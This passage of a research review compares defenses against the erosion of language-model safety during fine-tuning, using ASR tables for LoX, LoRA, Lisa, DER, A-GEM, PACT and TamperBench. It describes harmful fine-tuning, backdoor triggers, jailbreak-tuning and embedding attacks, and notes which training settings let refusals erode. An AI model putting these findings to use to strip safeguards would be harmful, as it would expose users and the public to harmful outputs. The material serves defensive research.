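Perin and colleagues explain the protection by mapping how the ASR changes as the safety-trained model's weights change. One axis of the map is the direction in which LoX moves the weights, and the other is the average direction in which fine-tuning moves them. The original model sits in a narrow valley of low ASR, and benign fine-tuning can push it out. LoX moves the model to a wider, flatter area, where the ASR stays low after the same fine-tuning.

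If this is right, the protection should disappear once fine-tuning moves the weights far enough. In one test that fits this prediction, Perin and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K at twice the usual learning rate. The LoX model did no better than the undefended one after one or six passes through the data, and worse after two. On Dolly, also at a higher learning rate, they compared the most helpful version of each model. The ASR was 60% without LoX and 33% with it, so LoX still prevented 45% of the erosion.

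The map covers only Alpaca and GSM8K, so it doesn't show whether the area is also flat in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also lie outside the two-dimensional slice, and Perin and colleagues plot only the point on the slice nearest to each model.

The strongest directions of the safety update may not be specific to safety, either. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, fine-tuned five models on math problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the top directions of the safety update. This increased both math ability and harmfulness more than keeping random directions did. When they removed the top directions from a model fine-tuned on a mixture of both kinds of data, harmfulness and math ability fell together. They conclude that any weight change along these directions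 has a large effect on behavior.

This undermines the idea that LoX strengthens a separate safety component in the weights, and it may explain why LoX makes the model less helpful. The measured protection is still consistent with this finding, because LoX changes the starting weights and doesn't filter the user's update. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that useful and harmful updates had about the same proportion of their size along the top directions, so there is no obvious reason for LoX to work better on one kind of data than on the other.

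*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect any such protection to weaken as training continues. In its model, safety depends on a few directions in weight space where the loss is sharply curved. Benign fine-tuning may avoid these directions at first, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gradually steers the weights toward them. The damage to safety then grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16.

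### Limiting how fine-tuning moves the weights

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

Here a is a scaling constant and r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 32 trains about 262,000. People mostly use LoRA to save memory, but it also limits the change to each weight matrix to at most r directions.

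Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on the loss. At each step it finds the nearby change that raises the loss most and then trains the weights to do well despite it:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon)$$

This objective has the same form as Vaccine's, except that ε perturbs weights instead of embeddings and the loss is computed on the user's data. The adaptive version, ASAM, allows larger perturbations to larger weights.

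Each of these methods flattens a different loss. Nguyen and colleagues' Antibody flattens the loss on harmful answers. ASAM flattens the loss on the user's own examples, which doesn't guarantee that refusals will be stable.

Guo and colleagues compared ordinary full fine-tuning with LoRA and ASAM on Alpaca, training for five passes through 100 or 5,000 examples. GPT-4o mini judged answers to the HEx-PHI requests. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 6.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models' MMLU scores for general knowledge were 68.6% and 74.3%, respectively.

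| Model | Method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| | LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| | ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full fine-tuning | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| | LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| | ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 61.9% |

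With 100 examples, both LoRA models were slightly safer after fine-tuning than before. With 5,000, LoRA prevented 41% of the safety loss in Llama and 96% in Qwen. ASAM prevented 17% of the loss in Llama and 55% in Qwen with 100 examples, and almost none in either with 5,000. The comparison may be unfair to ASAM, which used batches half the size of those in full fine-tuning and so made twice as many updates at the same learning rate.

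Extra safety training before fine-tuning was no substitute for these limits. Guo and colleagues trained other versions of Llama on 256 or about 10,000 refusals, which lowered the ASR to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively. In a version trained with DPO, the ASR also rose from 0% to 67%. LoRA was also less protective in the version trained on 256 refusals, where the ASR reached 24.5% with 100 examples, compared with 2.4% in the standard model.

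The results may help explain why all but one of the tests of Vaccine and Booster found little damage from benign data. Most of the tests used LoRA, while the one that found substantial damage updated all the weights.

### How much the models lost besides safety

Full fine-tuning did a lot of damage to the models' general abilities in these experiments. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was 28.0%, barely above chance, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, had fallen from 82.2% to 55.4%. Few companies would deploy this model, even if it still refused harmful requests. Even 100 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost 14 points, although Qwen's fell by less than five.

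Guo and colleagues argue that safety is unusually fragile because it drops much further than other skills. They trained Llama on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on 100 Alpaca examples. Its SciQ accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, much less than the rise in ASR, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. A small shift in how a model begins its answers can turn a refusal into compliance, but it doesn't change the correct answer to a science question.

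The training was also more aggressive than in the 2023 benign runs. For full fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues used the learning rate and number of passes that Qi and colleagues had used with explicitly harmful data. Their 75.4% is therefore a poor estimate of what a careful user would see, but it shows that benign data can do nearly as much damage as harmful data when the training is aggressive enough.

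LoRA may protect safety partly because the model learns less from the fine-tuning data. A model that had learned nothing would also keep its refusals, and general tests such as MMLU don't measure how well a model has learned from Alpaca. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for reporting safety together with how well the model learned its task. In its LoRA experiments, two 8-billion-parameter models gained less accuracy on their tasks than smaller models did, and they were about as harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca as before.

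Other benign fine-tuning runs with LoRA made models less safe. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on tasks from several domains raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. *SaLoRA* (2025) also reports that LoRA and its variants weakened safety when the data contained nothing harmful. When Orgad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly using rank 128 and a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁴, its StrongREJECT score on harmful requests reached 0.30. Guo and colleagues used a lower rank (32) and a lower learning rate (2×10⁻⁴). How much LoRA limits weight changes therefore depends on its settings, and some settings allow enough change for safety to erode.

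### The output-routing account

Guo and colleagues propose that after benign fine-tuning, a safety-trained model still represents harmful requests as harmful but no longer refuses them. They call the step from representation to refusal "output routing" and place it in the last layers. LoRA and ASAM would then help by limiting changes to the routing, but over a long training run, small changes would still add up to a large one.

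Their first evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, which approximates how much a small weight change Δθ shifts the model's answers to harmful requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\left[g g^{\top}\right]$$

In these measurements, g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of F, which measures sensitivity to weight changes in the worst direction. Safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, while sharpness for science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2.

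This rise may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is close to zero, so measured sharpness is low. As refusals become less likely, the gradient usually grows, and sharpness rises with it. This effect wouldn't explain why sharpness rose at the end of the model but kept falling in the middle layers, so the location of the rise is more informative than the rise itself.

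They then looked at which first words each layer favored. After benign fine-tuning, support for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but support for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin in favor of refusal. This result is little evidence of where the damage is, because only a normalization step and the word-predicting matrix come after the last layer. Copying its output therefore transfers almost everything that determines the first word, wherever in the network the models differ.

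The recovery experiments are more persuasive. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on just ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. Without any further training, starting the answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000. A model that could no longer recognize harmful requests would probably need more than a few safety examples or a fixed opening phrase. However, the general tests used after recovery would not show whether the model had also started to refuse harmless requests.

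*DataShield* (2026) supports the same account. After benign fine-tuning, the models it tested still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally but had a stronger tendency to comply. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of prompt also stay separable after harmful fine-tuning. They also found that restoring a middle layer's original state can bring refusals back.

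Guo and colleagues contrast their account with gradient conflict, the idea that benign data reduces safety when its gradients resemble those of harmful data. They used He and colleagues' method to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Full fine-tuning on these raised Llama's ASR to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Low-conflict examples chosen by a second method raised it to 66.7%. Conflict is therefore not necessary for a large loss of safety, but avoiding it prevented about a third of the rise in the first test. In the version trained on 10,000 refusals, the second method's examples did more damage than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%), so choosing data this way is an unreliable defense.

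### LoRA on harmful data

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only on benign data, so their results can't show whether LoRA or ASAM protects against harmful examples. In their survey, Li and colleagues tested LoRA on both kinds of data. After one pass through 5,000 Alpaca examples, the ASR fell from 18% to 5% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and rose from 0% to 1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When 5% of the 5,000 examples were harmful, the ASR reached 96% and 94%, respectively.

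They did not run full fine-tuning on the same mixture, but its ASR could not have exceeded 100%, so LoRA prevented at most about 5% of the safety loss in Llama and 6% in Qwen.

Harmful LoRA training can also fail if the learning rate is low. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), rank-32 LoRA on harmful data gave an average ASR of 1.3% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 67.5% at 5×10⁻⁵. A company that sells fine-tuning could keep the learning rate low for every customer, but customers' models would then learn less.

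## Do defenses applied during fine-tuning work equally well on both kinds of data?

Besides limiting how far the weights move, a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can add safety examples to their data or change the training objective so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues give the best evidence on these defenses, because they tested several on the same tasks with and without harmful examples. Dark experience replay, which trains the model to reproduce its original outputs on stored harmful requests, prevented nearly all the safety loss in both cases. Gradient projection did about as well on benign data but much worse when a tenth of the data was harmful.

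These defenses are also easier to compare than changes to safety training. Every method in a test starts from the same safety-trained model, so a lower score afterwards can't come from a safer starting point.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defense adds refusals to the user's data. Later papers call it SafeInstr and attribute it to Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, they fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

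Bianchi and colleagues started with pretrained models that had no safety training to lose, so the safety examples taught them to refuse in the first place, which is not quite a test of preserving safety. The fine-tuning data also contained nothing harmful. With 2,000 safety examples, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to "shoot" a photo. Safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") reduced harmful answers to instructions less than examples phrased as instructions did.

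Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data hardly helped against explicitly harmful data in Perin and colleagues' tests of LoX, which used three safety examples for every 100 harmful ones. Alssum and colleagues used one safety example for every two harmful ones. After poisoned fine-tuning on three tasks, their attack success rate was 5.8% to 7.2% with mixing and 76.7% to 86.9% without it. If the rate was near 0% before fine-tuning, mixing prevented about 92% of the safety loss. This supports the suspicion that the LoX tests used too few safety examples, although nearly all the data in those tests was harmful, compared with a tenth in Alssum and colleagues' tests.

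### Alternating between safety and task data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, keep the two kinds of data apart. Their method trains on safety examples for a while, then on the user's data, and repeats the cycle. A penalty keeps the weights close to where the previous phase left them:

$$\min_{w}\ \ell_{\text{phase}}(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w-w_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

Here ℓ_phase is the loss on whichever data the current phase uses (safety examples or the user's data), w_prev is the weights at the end of the previous phase, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, each phase runs for a fixed number of steps instead of finding the exact minimum, by default 100 on safety data and 900 on the user's data.

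Huang and colleagues added the penalty because alternation alone works poorly when the safety phase is short. At a poison ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 51.6 with no safety steps, 46.0 with phases of equal length, and 48.4 with the shorter safety phase of the 100/900 split. They found that the weights drifted further between phases when the safety phase was short, and concluded that this drift probably weakened the protection.

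The table gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B after fine-tuning on 5,000 SST2 examples. VLGuard, like SafeInstr, mixes safety examples into the user's data.

| Method | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 95.3% |
| VLGuard | 33.8 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 95.3% |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 94.8% |
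| Lisa's penalty without safety data | 31.4 | 31.6 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 87.0% |

Lisa prevented 88% of the harm added by harmful examples at a poison ratio (p) of 0.05, but only 54% at 0.3. A model given only further safety training instead of the user's data scored about 34, so clean SST2 did almost no damage. The results at p = 0 therefore don't show whether Lisa prevents the safety loss caused by benign data.

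Lisa's protection can also come from the model learning less during fine-tuning. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on GSM8K with a poison ratio of 0.2 at several learning rates. At 10⁻⁵, Lisa lowered the harmful score from 80.1 to 64.4, but it also lowered math accuracy from 23.1% to 13.6%. At 10⁻⁴, accuracy was the same with and without Lisa, and Lisa lowered the harmful score only from 77.8 to 73.2.

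### Treating safety as an earlier task

Alssum and colleagues borrow their methods from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones. They treat safety training as the old task and training on the customer's data as the new one. In the formulas below, ℓ_user is the ordinary prediction loss on the customer's data and θ_safe are the weights after safety training.

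Dark experience replay (DER) stores some harmful requests x together with the logits z that the safety-trained model produced for them. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DER}}=\ell_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2\right]$$

where f_θ(x) gives the current model's logits. Matching the logits preserves more than the wording of the refusal, because they also record how strongly the model preferred it to other answers.

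Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) also stores safety examples but doesn't train on them. At each step it computes the gradient g_user on the customer's data and the gradient g_safe on the stored examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps with the customer's task would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

$$g = g_{\text{user}}-\frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

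The gradient projection mentioned above makes the new gradient perpendicular to g_safe, so a small step barely changes the loss on the stored examples.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for safety:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}=\ell_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, which is large when a small change in that weight has a large effect on the safety task.

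Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples during fine-tuning. It keeps the model's last hidden states on the customer's own data close to those of the safety-trained model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LwF}}=\ell_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{user}}\left[\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_{\text{safe}}}(x)\|^2\right]$$

Alssum and colleagues tried two other methods, but only on benign data. Refresh Learning trains on stored refusals and adds a short unlearning step before each update. MagMax merges the safety-trained model with the fine-tuned one. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the two models' changes from the pretrained model.

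### The same tasks with and without harmful examples

They gave the pretrained Llama2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on math problems (GSM8K), film reviews (SST2) or Python programming. In the poisoned runs, a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful ones from BeaverTails. The methods that use safety data during fine-tuning had 250 safety examples for math and film reviews and 500 for programming. The table shows the ASR, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. A dash means they did not report a result. Safe LoRA, an existing defense included for comparison, limits the weight changes to directions associated with safety training.

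| Method | GSM8K, benign | GSM8K, poisoned | SST2, benign | SST2, poisoned | Code, benign | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.0% | 76.7% | 6.2% | 78.3% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 1.6% | 15.0% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | – | 6.6% | – | 1.2% |
| SafeInstr | – | 5.8% | – | 6.4% | – | 7.2% |
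| Safe LoRA | – | 24.4% | – | 72.4% | – | 35.5% |
| EWC | 44.8% | – | 1.6% | – | 8.7% | – |
| MagMax | 16.0% | – | 2.2% | – | 9.3% | – |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | – | 0.2% | – | 0.0% | – |

In these experiments, unlike most with GSM8K, benign fine-tuning did a lot of damage for defenses to prevent. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on clean GSM8K did almost no damage to a model built on the same pretrained Llama. The two teams used different safety data, training settings and test requests, so the math problems alone can't account for the 66%.

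A-GEM's effectiveness dropped the most when harmful examples were added. Assuming the safety-trained model's ASR started near 0%, A-GEM prevented 99% of the safety loss from clean GSM8K and 78% of the loss from the poisoned version, while DER prevented 99% and 97%. On the programming task, the percentage prevented fell from 99% to 92% for A-GEM and from 99% to 98% for DER. The same calculation would mean little for SST2, because the clean version raised the undefended model's ASR to only 6.2%.

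Lisa also did well on both versions of GSM8K, and its 0% on the clean version is much better evidence than the SST2 run in its own paper. But the model trained with Lisa solved only 19.6% of the math problems, compared with 22.0% for DER and 24.8% for the undefended model.

The LwF results need checking because they may contain a copying error. All three ASR figures are the same for benign and poisoned data, as are the accuracies on GSM8K (20.4%) and SST2 (94.5%), and separate training runs rarely agree this closely. LwF's apparent resistance to poisoned data also disappears abruptly at higher poison ratios. On GSM8K, its ASR was 55.6% at a ratio of 0.2 and 59.9% at 0.3, while DER's stayed below 5% and Lisa's reached only 7.1%.

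Part of the reason may be that LwF's penalty uses only the customer's data. On harmful examples, the penalty pulls the model toward hidden states that originally led to refusals, while the prediction loss pulls it toward harmful answers. As the share of harmful examples grows, LwF has no stored refusals to offset them. Alssum and colleagues offer a related explanation, that matching hidden states becomes difficult when the new data is very unlike the original model's training data.

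They did not test EWC on poisoned data, but the Lisa experiments did. As the poison ratio increased from 0 to 0.3, EWC's harmful score rose from 38.3 to 46.5, compared with 34.6 to 53.6 for no defense. The smaller rise is not good evidence of partial protection, because EWC had largely prevented the model from learning the task. Its accuracy on SST2 was 45% with clean data and 14% or less with any harmful data, while guessing between the two labels would give about 50%.

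### Does harmful data add a contradiction?

Alssum and colleagues argue that benign data only makes a model forget its safety training, while harmful data also contradicts that training. If they are right, methods designed only to prevent forgetting should work less well on harmful data than on benign data.

A-GEM's results fit this prediction, especially on GSM8K. Without a defense, the model's ASR was not much higher after poisoned fine-tuning (76.7%) than after benign fine-tuning (66.0%). With A-GEM, it was 18 times as high after poisoned fine-tuning as after benign fine-tuning. If the harmful examples had only caused a little more of the same safety loss, a method that prevented nearly all of the loss from benign fine-tuning should have prevented most of the additional loss too.

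However, the ASR can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't measure how entrenched a model's compliance is. Poisoned data may have eroded the model's safety much more than clean data did while raising the ASR by only 11 points. In that case, A-GEM may have failed because the erosion was more severe rather than different in kind. Comparing the two kinds of data at several strengths, with the undefended ASR well below its maximum, would help separate these explanations.

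DER doesn't fit the prediction as well. It was also designed to prevent forgetting, yet harmful examples raised its ASR by only 1.2 to 5.2 points. This is probably because DER keeps training on harmful requests, so it can reverse damage as well as limit it. A-GEM only removes the part of an update that conflicts with its stored examples. If an update makes the model more compliant on requests unlike those examples, A-GEM has no term to restore refusals. The table therefore supports the idea that contradictory examples are a problem for gradient projection, but it doesn't show that remedies for forgetting generally fail on harmful data.

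### The cost in unnecessary refusals

Some of the safest models also refused many harmless requests. After poisoned fine-tuning, Alssum and colleagues tested models on three sets of safe prompts that sound dangerous. Models trained with Lisa refused 8.5% to 23.5% of these prompts, depending on the task, and those trained with DER refused 8.9% to 16.1%. The undefended model refused about 1%, but it also complied with most harmful requests. Models trained with LwF refused 3% or less, which would make LwF attractive if its low ASR at a poison ratio of 0.1 proves reliable.

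Using fewer safety examples did not weaken the protection much. On poisoned GSM8K, cutting them from 250 to 50, or one for every ten harmful examples, raised the ASR from 2.3% to 3.5% for DER and from 1.8% to 3.1% for Lisa. Alssum and colleagues did not report whether using fewer safety examples also reduced unnecessary refusals.

DER also did better on Mistral-7B, where its ASR on GSM8K was 7.1%, compared with 19.5% for Lisa and 12.5% for LwF. On Gemma-2B, Lisa had the lowest ASR (0.6%, against 4.0% for DER), but the model trained with Lisa solved only 21.0% of the math problems, compared with 32.6% with DER.

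### Constraining the first few tokens

A different defense needs no safety examples. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most, and six updates were enough to raise the ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%. They therefore designed an objective that limits changes to the start of the answer and leaves the rest nearly free:

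$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the current model gives to the next token of the training answer, π_aligned is the original model's probability, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning except for a weight on each token:

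$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the start of training, the current model is identical to the original and every weight is 1. As the current model becomes more likely than the original to produce a training token, that token's weight falls and training on it slows down. A larger β makes this happen sooner. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was originally, its weight is about 0.02 with β = 2 and 0.89 with β = 0.1.

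The objective does not depend on whether an example is harmful. But it should affect harmful examples more, because a safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, which fine-tuning has to raise a lot. The opening of a math solution is already fairly likely.

The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was between 0% and 1.8%. The backdoor attack trains the model to comply with harmful requests only when they contain a secret trigger, and its figures are for requests with the trigger.

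| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Share prevented, Llama-2 | Gemma-1.1, ordinary | Gemma-1.1, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 96% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity-shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 90% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor | 90.9% | 10.9% | 90% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| SAMSum (summaries of conversations) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 92% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
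| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 88% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 72% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

For Llama-2, the constraint worked about equally well on both kinds of data. It prevented 90% to 96% of the safety loss from the attacks and about 90% of the loss from the two benign datasets that substantially reduced safety. Benign data hardly affected Gemma's safety, so those runs provide little evidence about whether the constraint works on benign data. The constraint only slightly reduced performance on summaries and database queries, but it lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.7% to 37.4%.

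Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal after the first words of a harmful answer, so that its safety training would affect more than the opening. This version lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on benign data, but it remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Protecting the opening during fine-tuning therefore seems to be the better defense against harmful data.

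### Tests on newer models

The constraint did much worse in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on newer models with 5,000 examples. After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned GSM8K, the ASR on HarmBench requests was 78.5% with the constraint and 87.0% without it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 80.0% and 94.5%, and the constraint also reduced accuracy on the math problems from 81.7% to 56.0%. These runs used 500 harmful examples instead of 100, and about 7,500 updates. The constraint slows changes to the first tokens but doesn't stop them, so a long enough run could still overcome it.

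Their own method, PACT, protects particular tokens instead of particular positions. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its pretrained version on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, PACT penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of these tokens throughout the answer. After they fine-tuned Qwen on news classification using data that was one-tenth harmful, its HarmBench ASR was 13.5% with PACT, 45.5% with the first-token constraint and 95.0% with no defense.

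When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, fine-tuning without a defense raised the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was almost nothing to prevent. Wang and colleagues nevertheless credit PACT with reducing risks from benign fine-tuning, because the ASR on StrongREJECT fell from 1.60% before fine-tuning to 0.96% with PACT. But ordinary fine-tuning also lowered it, to 1.28%, and the difference between the two methods is about one answer in 300.

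*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bayesian Data Scheduler, which trains on safety examples and the user's data together and learns how much weight to give each of the user's examples. If an example's loss is above the weighted average, its weight falls. Harmful examples conflict with the safety data, so their loss tends to stay higher and the method gradually excludes them. On SST2, the harmful score was 1.1 with no harmful examples, 1.3 when 20% of the data was harmful and 1.8 when all of it was. Lisa's score in the same setup rose from 0.9 with no harmful examples to 39.1 at 20%. Hu and colleagues explain that Lisa can't reduce the weight of harmful examples, so it needs more safety data as their share grows.

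This advantage may not extend to benign data, which has no harmful examples to exclude. Training on safety data at the same time could still help, and the weighting might reduce the influence of benign examples that conflict with refusals. The SST2 run can't show either effect, because the undefended model's harmful score was only 1.3.

### Repairs after fine-tuning

A provider can also repair the model after fine-tuning. Antidote runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model, scores each weight by its size times the strength of its input, and sets the top-scoring weights (20% by default) to zero. At a poison ratio of 0.1 on SST2, this lowered the harmful score from 79.0 to 61.2. With clean data, the score was 52.3 without the repair and 52.9 with it, but there was probably no damage to repair, since a GSM8K model trained at too low a rate to learn its task scored 52.8. *Panacea* (Wang,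 Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a small change to the finished weights in the direction that most increases the loss on harmful answers. On GSM8K, this lowered the harmful score from 45.8 to 20.1 at a poison ratio of 0.1, and from 5.2 to 1.8 with clean data. The clean result is mildly encouraging, but benign data can have raised the score by at most 5.2 points, and the same change might have made the model safer even if fine-tuning had done no damage. The change also reduced accuracy on the math problems from 16.4% to 15.0%.

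## What happens when many defenses face the same tests?

Most of the results so far come from separate papers that use different models, data and scoring, so one defense can look better than another because it faced an easier test. TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, puts many models through the same benign and harmful fine-tuning. The contrast between the two is clearest for contrastive representation learning (CRL), a defense that separates a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless text. After benign fine-tuning, the average harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious tampering, it was 0.85 with or without CRL.

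The defense may appear to work on only one kind of data because the malicious runs were also much stronger. In a further experiment, Booster almost completely stopped a weak harmful run but failed against strong ones.

### The models, the tampering and the search

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with public weights and between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using weights that the designers of each defense had released:

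- CRL and tampering attack resistance (TAR).
- Circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal representations of harmful content so that it produces nonsense instead.
- Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's hidden states during safety training, much as Vaccine does.
- ReFAT, which simulates an attack that removes the model's internal signal for refusing.

Each model faced nine kinds of tampering. The two benign kinds are full fine-tuning and LoRA fine-tuning on passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. The seven malicious kinds are full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmful examples in French, three forms of jailbreak-tuning, and an embedding attack. Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to comply when a request comes with a particular kind of jailbreak. The embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimizes the numbers fed into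 the model in place of words.

Every fine-tuning run draws on 1,350 examples. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tries 40 combinations of settings, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. The learning rate ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and the number of steps from 16 to 1,024. The search also varies the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. Only the embedding attack uses fixed settings, because each run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

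This test is much harder than the ones in most defenses' own papers, where the attacker usually had a handful of settings. It is also fairer in one respect. Each model is attacked with the settings that work best against it, so no defense benefits from a learning rate that happens to suit it.

### Why the benchmark caps the loss of ability

After each trial, Hossain and colleagues measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, using GPT-4o mini as the judge, and general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer choices. They discard trials that lower MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10% and report the most harmful of the rest:

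$$H=\max_{t\in\{1,\dots,40\}} S_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss of accuracy}_t\le 10\%$$

where S_t is the StrongREJECT score after trial t.

Without the cap, the search often picks a model so damaged that it would be of little use to an attacker. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap, the most harmful full fine-tuning run on the ReFAT model reduced its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to 0%. A badly damaged model can still score high on StrongREJECT because the benchmark rates how specific and convincing an answer is, but not whether the instructions would work.

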